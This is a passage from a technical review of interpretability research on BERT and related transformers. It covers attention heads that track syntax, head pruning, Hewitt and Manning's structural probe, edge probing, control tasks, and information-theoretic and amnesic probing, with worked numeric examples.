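| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

For determiners and direct objects, the best heads beat a fixed-offset guess by margins far too large to come from picking the best of 144 heads. The margin is smaller for subjects, and for nouns that modify nouns the best head does no better than the fixed offset. No single head does well on grammatical relations overall. When a head's relation doesn't apply to a word, the word's attention in that head often goes to the separator token [SEP].

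If each head covers only a few relations, a combination might recover the whole tree. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights, leaving BERT itself unchanged. The probability that word $i$ governs word $j$ is

$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{k}w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

where $\alpha^{k}_{ij}$ is the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are learned. This classifier found the right governor for 61% of words. In a second version, the coefficients also depended on the two words, represented by GloVe vectors, which are fixed word embeddings from outside BERT. With "the" and "cat", for example, this version can rely on head 8-11. It reached 77%.

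A small network given only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words reached 58% without any data from BERT, so the attention weights alone were barely better than this baseline. Combining the attention weights with the GloVe vectors was 19 points better than the baseline, but the same combination reached only 30% when the attention came from a BERT whose layers had random weights. Training had therefore put a good deal of grammatical information into the attention maps, though reading it well also requires knowing the words.

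Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, ran a similar test without word vectors. They combined the 144 attention weights for each ordered pair of words into a vector and trained linear classifiers on these vectors. One classifier decided with 85.8% accuracy whether a dependency links the two words, and another chose among 30 types of dependency with 71.9% accuracy. The 85.8% was measured on a sample in which half the pairs had a link, but in a sentence of 20 words, only 19 of the 190 pairs do. If the classifier erred equally often on both kinds of pair, it would find about 16 of the real links and add about 24 false ones. The result is good evidence that the weights contain information about dependencies, but this accuracy on pairs is not enough to parse a sentence.

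### Removing heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested whether specialised heads matter to a model's output. They trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 48 heads. They ranked these heads using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score of the predicted word back through the network and divides it among the parts. Only a few heads in each layer ranked high, and these had recognisable roles. Positional heads put their largest weight on the word right before or after the current one in at least 90% of cases. Syntactic heads followed a grammatical dependency at least 10% more accurately than always choosing the word at the best fixed position would. One head in the first layer picked out the rarest words of the sentence.

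The accuracy of the syntactic heads varied with the training text. After training on standard translation data, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 45% of the time, compared with 35% for a baseline that always picks a fixed position. After training on film subtitles, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the baseline. Voita and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the grammatical person of the subjects. First and second person make up about 9% of subjects in the standard data and 53% in the subtitles, which makes identifying the subject more useful for translating subtitles.

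They then let training itself decide which heads to remove. Each head's output was multiplied by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and the training loss included a penalty on open gates:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\big(1-P(g_i=0)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, the English-Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. On subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. Pruning removed the specialised heads last, and with 17 heads left the model still had every role. Since the penalty did not favour any role, this is good evidence that the roles are useful. The remaining heads also changed during pruning, and some positional heads began to follow dependencies as well, so a grammatical function is evidently not tied to a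 particular head.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In a translation model with 96 encoder heads, they zeroed one head at a time. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and 4 of those raised it. They also tested a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reducing one layer at a time to its single best head. None of these reductions changed the model's accuracy significantly.

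These results don't imply that most heads can be removed at once. Michel and colleagues removed heads throughout the network, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeably hurting performance, but beyond that it dropped sharply. Voita and colleagues could remove 79% of the encoder heads, partly because they let the rest of the encoder adjust.

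### Why a model can spare a head that follows grammar

Suppose that a model has to choose between "bark" and "barks" after a plural subject. Two of its heads detect the plural, and each adds 2 to the logit of "bark". Without them, "barks" leads by 1 logit. "Bark" therefore wins by 3 with both heads and by 1 with either head alone, and the model chooses "barks" only if both are removed. Removing one head at a time would make each seem dispensable, although the model depends on what they do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes this as a general problem with judging importance by removal. The review also places Voita and colleagues' positional heads among the least important, but the original paper ranks them among the most important.

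The measured effect of removing a head also depends on the task. A model can often tell whether one sentence follows from another by comparing their words, and a translation with one wrong verb ending can still get a nearly perfect score. None of the three 2019 head studies removed BERT's direct-object head and then tested how BERT handles direct objects, so they don't show what that head contributes where it should matter most.

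Theoretical work offers further reasons for surplus heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer that must find one relevant token. For some variants of the softmax, the layer needs about one head per hidden feature in the data, so with 8 heads and 3 features, about 5 heads can be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that separate heads reduce interference between relations, as long as each head's keys have enough coordinates. On this account, we would expect both specialised heads and heads that can be pruned safely.

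### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole tree in the hidden states. They started from the tree distance, the number of links on the path between two words. For the example sentence, the distances are:

| | The | old | dogs | bark | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| old | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
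| dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| bark | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| loudly | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table determines the tree, because the pairs at distance 1 are exactly the linked ones. A set of hidden states whose distances matched the table would therefore contain the tree. But hidden states contain much else besides grammar, so there is no reason to expect a match between the raw vectors. Hewitt and Manning allowed for this with a matrix $B$, which can discard or rescale directions before one measures the distance:

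$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

They used the squared distance because it worked better in practice. Suppose that the hidden states have five coordinates, of which the last has nothing to do with grammar, and that $B$ simply drops it:

| Word | $h$ | $Bh$ |
|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| old | (1, 0, 0, 1, 4) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| dogs | (1, 0, 0, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
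| bark | (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| loudly | (0, 1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

The difference between "The" and "loudly" is (1, −1, 1, 0, 4), with a squared length of 19. Multiplying it by $B$ gives (1, −1, 1, 0), with a squared length of 3, which is the tree distance between the two words. For the other nine pairs, the squared length after multiplying by $B$ also equals the tree distance.

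In a real model nobody knows $B$ in advance. Hewitt and Manning learned it from annotated sentences by minimising

$$\min_B\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{T_s}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$ and $d_{T_s}$ is the distance in its tree. (Hewitt's online explanation, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, prints this formula without the absolute value, which would reward ever larger predicted distances.) The same $B$ has to serve every sentence.

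An imperfect probe might place "The" at (1, 0, 1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0, 1, 0). Its squared distances to the other four words are then 1.16 for "old", 1.36 for "dogs", 2.36 for "bark" and 3.36 for "loudly". The errors add up to 1.92. Since the formula counts each pair in both orders, the loss is 2 × 1.92 / 25, or about 0.15.

Joining all the words by the links with the smallest total distance gives a tree, called the minimum spanning tree. Here it links "The" to "old" instead of "dogs" and gets the other three links right. The share of correct links, ignoring direction, is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), which is 75% here. A rule that links every word to the next one gives the same tree, so a probe with this error does no better than that rule.

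Hewitt and Manning also reported the rank correlation between true and predicted distances across all word pairs. A second probe, with its own matrix, predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, as the squared length $\lVert Bh\rVert^2$. In the example, the depths are 0 for "bark", 1 for "dogs" and "loudly", and 2 for "The" and "old". Depths give the direction of each link, which distances do not, because the governor is the word nearer the root.

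Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent language model, on *Wall Street Journal* sentences:

| Hidden states | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| The same, through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
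| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 of 24 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

BERT's middle layers score at least 20 points above every baseline, which is strong evidence that the trained hidden states contain more about the tree than word identity and position would supply. Accuracy stopped rising once $Bh$ had 64 or 128 coordinates, so a small subspace of the hidden states, which have 768 or 1,024 coordinates, is enough. The paper's claim that BERT embeds entire trees is somewhat too strong, because at 82.5% accuracy a 20-word sentence still has about three wrong links.

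### Why squared distance suits trees

Hewitt and Manning could not fully explain why squared distances worked better. Coenen and colleagues found a geometric reason, which the word "dogs" illustrates. It has three neighbours in the tree, "The", "old" and "bark", each at distance 1 from it and at distance 2 from one another. With ordinary distances, "The" and "old" can be 2 apart only if "dogs" lies exactly halfway between them on a straight line. "dogs" must also lie halfway between "The" and "bark", which puts "old" and "bark" at the same point, 0 apart instead of 2. So no arrangement of points, in any number of dimensions, has ordinary distances that match those in the tree.

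Squaring the distance removes the difficulty because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps, a path of $m$ links covers a squared distance of $m$. The vectors $Bh$ in the example are built this way, with one coordinate for each of the four links. Coenen and colleagues prove that any tree with $n$ nodes fits into $n-1$ dimensions in this way, and that for any power below 2 some tree doesn't fit. Powers above 2 always work, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

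A model wouldn't even need to coordinate the directions. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each word's vector could be its governor's vector plus a random step. In 1,024 dimensions, two words three links apart would then have a squared distance of 3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. (The paper's own formula for this spread is incorrect, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

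This makes the squared distance a natural choice but does not prove that BERT builds its vectors this way. In the ideal arrangement, every link has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues found average squared lengths from about 1.2 for some relations to 2.5 for others, and prepositions lay unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. They suspect that BERT represents something quantitative beyond the standard tree. Some of the variation could also come from the probe, which fits all sentences with one matrix.

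*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) questions the use of flat space for probes. Hyperbolic space is curved, and the room in it grows very quickly with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. The paper reports that a probe using this space is more sensitive to grammar in BERT, and suggests that ordinary probes underestimate how much grammar is there. The theorem by Coenen and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that flat space has room for any one tree, but not that a single low-dimensional map suits all of them.

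### Objections to the probe

Hewitt and Manning's probe could have learned to parse by itself, but its low scores on vectors without context and the simplicity of a linear map are evidence against this. Researchers have since developed stricter checks, including control tasks with arbitrary labels. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) does not train a probe. It masks one word, then also masks a second, and measures how much BERT's hidden state for the first changes. Trees built from these changes were only modestly better than a chain of neighbouring words when direction counted, but 12.2 points better on UUAS, which ignores direction. The method therefore recovers some grammatical structure without a trained map, although much less than the structural probe does.

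Telling grammar from meaning is harder. In ordinary text, "dogs" and "bark" are linked by both grammar and meaning, and a probe could connect them because dogs are known for barking. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Maudslay and Cotterell separated the two with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which have normal grammar but nonsense content words. They tested the structural probe and a second probe, which learns the same kind of matrix but is trained to get the tree's links right instead of every distance. Both did worse on nonsense than on ordinary sentences, so part of the original scores probably reflects meaning. However, invented words are also unfamiliar to BERT, so its hidden states may be poorer for them.

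The score also depends on the linguistic theory. Linguists disagree, for instance, about whether a preposition governs its noun or the other way round. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison of two annotation schemes in which BERT and ELMo fit one better than the other in most languages. The overview also reports that a single linear probe recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT in all the languages tested, which suggests that the languages share a subspace for grammar.

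A distance also cannot distinguish a subject from an object, or a governor from the word it governs. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses a proposal that the direction of the difference $Bh_i-Bh_j$ encodes this missing information. For example, the direction would be similar for every adjective and its noun. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) develops this idea into a probe that uses distance to detect whether two words are linked, and direction to identify the type and orientation of the link. If this is right, the structural probe's distances capture only part of the syntactic information in the hidden states.

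Hewitt and Manning's experiments measure only how well the probe's distances match a tree. As with any probe, this doesn't establish that BERT uses what the probe finds, a caution that *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) applies to research on syntax. Intervening on the probed subspace could show whether BERT uses it. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", "with the telescope" can belong to "saw" or to "boy". A researcher could shift the hidden states until the probe's distances place "with" next to "saw" instead of "boy", let the remaining layers run, and check whether BERT's prediction about who has the telescope changes.

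### Recent work on larger models

*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 160 works on linguistic knowledge inside pre-trained transformers. It credits Hewitt and Manning with starting much of this research, but describes their 2019 result more cautiously than they did, as the recovery of "partial syntactic dependencies". According to the review, it is controversial whether such models generalise about language or only learn which tokens occur together.

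*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with a measure of how linguistic information builds up across layers, to trace how a model arrives at a tree. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) says it is still unclear whether structural probes detect abstract grammar in these models or rely on other cues. It therefore examines how the probes' predictions depend on the number of words between two linked words, on depth in the tree, and on how unlikely each word is according to the model. The number of words between linked words matters a great deal for interpreting any UUAS, because simply linking each word to the next already scores 48.9%.

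Other researchers now use the probe as a measuring instrument. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a probe on ordinary annotated text for each layer of several large language models, then applies the probes without further fitting to questions and similar sentences in which a word such as "what" has moved from its usual place. Differences between sentence types in the distances the probes measure serve as evidence about structure that the training annotations don't contain. This goes further than Hewitt and Manning did, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that the probe responds to grammar and not to word order or meaning.

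### What a head and a probe each compute

Clark and colleagues compared their classifier's 77% with the structural probe's score of about 80% and inferred that BERT's vectors hold little more grammar than its attention maps. The comparison is too loose to support that inference, because their score counts a link as correct only if its direction is right, and the probe's score ignores direction. Their classifier also used all layers and outside word vectors, while the probe used only one layer.

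The formulas allow a better comparison. Leaving out scaling and bias terms, a head's attention score for two words is

$$(W_Qh_i)^{\top}(W_Kh_j)=h_i^{\top}\big(W_Q^{\top}W_K\big)h_j$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. With $A=B^{\top}B$, the probe's squared distance expands to

$$h_i^{\top}Ah_i+h_j^{\top}Ah_j-2\,h_i^{\top}Ah_j$$

An attention head and Hewitt and Manning's probe both compare two hidden states through a matrix. The probe's matrix is symmetric, so swapping the two words doesn't change its result, whereas swapping a verb and its object can change a head's score. More importantly, the head's matrix came from BERT's own training, while Hewitt and Manning trained the probe's matrix on annotated trees. Head 8-10's success at finding direct objects therefore shows that part of BERT computes that relation, even if the rest of the model doesn't need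 it. The probe supports a broader claim about the whole tree, but the researchers supplied the computation that recovers the tree.

The two answers are also connected. The weights of a head in layer 8 are computed from the hidden states that leave layer 7, where the probe on BERT-base did best. A layer 8 head that finds direct objects must therefore use grammatical information already in those hidden states. Its output may also add grammatical information to later hidden states, but neither an attention map nor a probe score can show whether it does. Testing this would require removing the head and measuring the distances again.

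The structural probe belongs to two of the survey's classes. It is geometric, since it learns a measure of distance under which the hidden states of a sentence form a tree. But like any other probe, it learns through supervised training, here on labels that linguists chose. A researcher studying unlabeled point clouds may find a shape that nobody had in mind, whereas a structural probe trained on dependency trees tests only for dependency trees. A high score doesn't rule out that another kind of structure would fit the same hidden states as well or better.

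## What a probe's accuracy shows

In part-of-speech labelling, one of the simplest probing tasks, a probe predicts from a word's hidden state whether the word is a noun, a verb, a determiner or another part of speech. Some words need context, since "bark" is a verb in "Dogs bark" and a noun in "The bark is rough". But most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that only identified each word would still score well. A powerful probe might also learn to compute the labels from hidden states that don't encode them in an easily usable form. High accuracy could therefore come from word identity or from the probe's own computation, and it doesn't show that the model uses part-of-speech information.

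### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, used one test, called edge probing, for eight linguistic tasks. The test treats each annotation as a labelled link, or edge, between stretches of text. For "Mary pushed John", the probe might have to predict from the vectors of "pushed" and "Mary" that Mary does the pushing. For part of speech, it receives the vector of a single token. The probe, a small two-layer network, receives only the vectors of the marked words, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those words' hidden states.

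To measure the contribution of context, Tenney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the model's word vectors alone, before any layer had mixed in other words. These are some of the F1 scores for BERT-large, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Word vectors only | Mix of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Type of dependency | 80.2 | 95.4 |
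| Type of named entity | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) | 75.7 | 91.4 |

The probe scores 96.9 for part of speech, 8.8 points above the word-vector baseline. BERT's layers therefore close about three quarters of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Without the baseline, a reader could credit the layers with much more of the score.

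Two more baselines for ELMo, the recurrent model, further reduce how much of the probe's accuracy can be credited to the model. In the first, Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. The scores still exceeded those of the word vectors alone, and the learned weights accounted for a little over 70% of the full model's improvement. In the second, the probe received only word vectors, but it also received those of one neighbour on each side. This closed an average of 72% of the gap between the word vectors alone and the full model. Most of the contextual information these tasks need is therefore in the adjacent words. ELMo did carry some information over longer distances. Its F1 score for dependency types fell by only 7 points as the distance between the two words grew from zero to eight tokens, while the baselines' scores fell much faster.

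### Do BERT's layers form a pipeline?

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, the next used those labels to parse the sentence, and later ones identified semantic roles and coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) claimed that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order.

They scored the layers in two ways. One lets the probe read a weighted mixture of all layers,

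$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is token $i$'s hidden state after layer $\ell$, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, and the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to 1. The probe learns the weights along with the task. Their centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\,s^{(\ell)}$, summarises where the probe gets its information. For layers 0 to 3 with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it is 2.0.

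The other score comes from a series of probes. The first reads only layer 0, the next reads layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in F1 from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

$$\bar E_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a model with three layers gives these scores:

| Layers available | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
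|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88 | 93 | 96 | 97 |
| Coreference | 75 | 77 | 82 | 90 |

The gains for part of speech are 5, 3 and 1, so its expected layer is (5 + 6 + 3) / 9, or about 1.6. For coreference the gains are 2, 5 and 8, and the expected layer is 2.4.

On the 24 layers of BERT-large, part of speech came first on both scores, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in BERT-base, at about the same relative depths. But for many tasks the two scores were highest in different layers, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow cues. Some tasks had no clear place among the layers. Identifying the semantic relation between two nouns, for instance, drew almost equally on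 all of them.

The order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT's early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only in later layers, after the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing smoked. Here the semantic role seems to have determined the entity type, which a strict pipeline would have decided earlier.

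This kind of average also depends on the test sentences. If the coreference data in the example had contained more easy pairs, the gains might have been 8, 5 and 2 instead of 2, 5 and 8. The expected layer would then be 1.6, the same as for part of speech, even though the model had not changed. The mixing weights have a different weakness, because a layer whose hidden states are twice as long needs only half the weight to contribute as much to the formula.

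Later studies varied the design. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) trained probes on single layers as well as on mixtures of layers, in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. Probing single layers matters because a probe that can also use earlier layers can't show that a later layer has lost information. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) examined how the choice of linguistic theory affects probing results. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) compared several relatives of BERT and found that linguistic knowledge isn't concentrated in the same layers in all of them.

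Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) made the most direct challenge in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, which re-examines the 2019 probes and concludes that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their probe, GridLoc, also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and with it they found stronger regularities than those between layers. They still regard BERT's structure as linguistically grounded. The average order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick measured may well be real, but it is weak evidence that BERT processes a sentence in those steps.

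### Control tasks

These layer scores come from trained probes, so they depend on what the probe can learn by itself as well as on the layer's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the probe's contribution in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task for part of speech. The researcher first assigns each distinct word a random tag, and then relabels the whole corpus with these tags. "Dogs" might become an adverb and "bark" a determiner. Every occurrence of "bark" gets the same false tag, whether it is a noun or a verb in its sentence. The control tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

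$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose a linear probe labels 95% of words correctly on the real task and 65% on the control task, while a multilayer probe reaches 96% and 90%. The multilayer probe's selectivity is only 6 points, compared with 30 for the linear one, so memorised words could explain much more of its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern on part-of-speech tagging, where linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy. On a harder task, predicting the links of a dependency tree, multilayer probes were more accurate. Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes, often didn't achieve this. Dropout switches off random neurons during training.

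Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did. The probe may still have relied on grammar. Selectivity also depends on the hidden states. A layer that no longer distinguishes individual words would make the control task harder and so raise selectivity, even if it represents parts of speech no better than earlier layers do.

The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which reads labels by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore disputes the control task's assumption that the representation gives no help with random tags. A probe can learn those tags only from a representation that identifies words, as a model's hidden states usually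 do.

A control also has to match the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any link between a label and its state. The probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, so position alone can't account for their scores. The average margins in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, were 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

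### A perfect probe would measure the sentence

Hewitt and Liang's work encourages researchers to restrain their probes. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the reverse in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information hidden states contain about a label, the natural measure is mutual information,

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

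where $T$ is the label, $R$ is the hidden state, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state. If "bark" is a noun in half of its occurrences and a verb in the other half, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If the hidden state settles the matter every time, the mutual information is also 1 bit.

The model computes the hidden state $R$ from the sentence $S$ (in a decoder, from the part up to that word), so $R$ can't contain information about the label $T$ that $S$ lacks. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from the hidden state. Then $I(T;S)\le I(T;R)$ as well, so the two quantities are equal.

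The argument also applies to an untrained model, because random weights would preserve the same information as long as they gave different sentences different representations. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score on BERT, an untrained copy of BERT and the plain text. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing a representation and learning the task are the same thing, that researchers should always use the best probe available, and that probing for linguistic properties may in a sense not be well grounded.

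Real probes only approximate the true probabilities $p(T\mid R)$ with their own estimate $q(T\mid R)$. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) adopts Pimentel and colleagues' formulation and notes that the mutual information is intractable. One can rewrite it as

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(T\mid R)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The middle term is the cross-entropy, the loss that most probes minimise in training. The last term is the average error of the probe's probabilities, which nobody can observe. Suppose a probe always gives the correct tag for "bark" a probability of 0.8. Its cross-entropy is $-\log_2 0.8$, or 0.32 bits, so it recovers 0.68 of the 1 bit. The missing 0.32 bits are then due entirely to the error in its probabilities, and a stronger probe would recover more of them.

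### How easily a probe can read the label

The proof is sound, but total information is the wrong quantity for most questions about a model. An encrypted sentence also contains all the information in the original, but nobody would say that encryption represents parts of speech. A model's layers can put information into a form that simple operations can read.

Suppose that "bark" has the hidden state (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when it is a noun, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is a verb, with all four states equally common. No straight line separates nouns from verbs, so the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy always gives each tag a probability of one half. Now suppose a feed-forward block with two neurons computes $\max(0,x+y)$ and $\max(0,-x-y)$ and writes their sum into a third coordinate. That coordinate is 2 for nouns and 0 for verbs, so a linear probe can tell them apart with near certainty.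 The mutual information between the hidden state and the tag is 1 bit both before and after the block, but now a linear map can extract it. This matters to the model too, because attention heads compute their queries, keys and values with linear maps.

Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes this precise. It allows only predictors from a chosen family $\mathcal V$, such as linear probes:

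$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-\min_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(T\mid R)\big]$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that the family can reach without the hidden state as input. In the example, the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1. Processing can therefore increase usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. The drawback is that every result is relative to the family chosen.

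Voita and Titov's description length, also from 2020, measures ease of extraction by how much a probe has to learn before it predicts well. In their setup, a sender has the hidden states and their labels, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the two share a probe that gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But the receiver starts without a trained probe, and sending one would also take bits.

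The online version avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities for the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If the $B$ blocks end at labels $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_B$, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{B-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid h_j)$$

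where $y_j$ is the label that goes with hidden state $h_j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Each term is the cross-entropy on labels that the probe has not yet seen, so the sum rewards probes that learn quickly.

Take 16 labels with four possible tags, and compare two layers of a model. The table gives the probability that the probe assigns to each correct tag, and the cost of the block:

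| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | no labels | 0.25, 8 bits | 0.25, 8 bits |
| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.5, 4 bits | 0.25, 8 bits |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.9, 1.2 bits | 0.5, 8 bits |
| Total | | 13.2 bits | 24 bits |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 32 bits. If probes trained on all 16 labels reached the same accuracy on new text, their accuracy would not distinguish the two layers, but the description length shows that the probe needed far fewer examples to learn the tags from layer A.

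The same reasoning explains why description length separates real tags from control tags. With four random tags, encoding the tag of a word that has not yet appeared takes at least 2 bits on average, however good the probe is, so a thousand distinct words take at least 2,000 bits. Real tags can take far fewer, because a probe that has learned to recognise nouns can label a new one correctly. Accuracy can be similar for real and random labels, and it isn't much higher for trained models than for untrained ones. In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length distinguished both pairs.

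This largely answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection, since a trained model can shorten the description without adding information. But the description's length still depends on the type of probe and how the data is divided. Barez and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can mislead. They cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model a researcher has in mind.

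### Removing what the probe finds

A short description still leaves open whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this by removing the property and observing what the model can no longer do. If a probe reads the property along the direction $w$, the method subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along $w$:

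$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Suppose that $w=(1,-1)$ and that "bark" has the hidden state (4, 2) as a noun and (2, 4) as a verb. The product $h\cdot w$ is 2 for the noun and −2 for the verb, and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 2. Subtracting the component along $w$ therefore changes the noun's state to (4, 2) − (1, −1) = (3, 3) and the verb's to (2, 4) + (1, −1) = (3, 3). The two states are now identical, so no probe can distinguish them.

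In a real model with hundreds of coordinates, a second probe can often find the property again along another direction. Amnesic probing therefore uses iterative nullspace projection, a 2020 method by Ravfogel and colleagues. It trains a linear probe, removes every direction the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until linear probes do no better than guessing.

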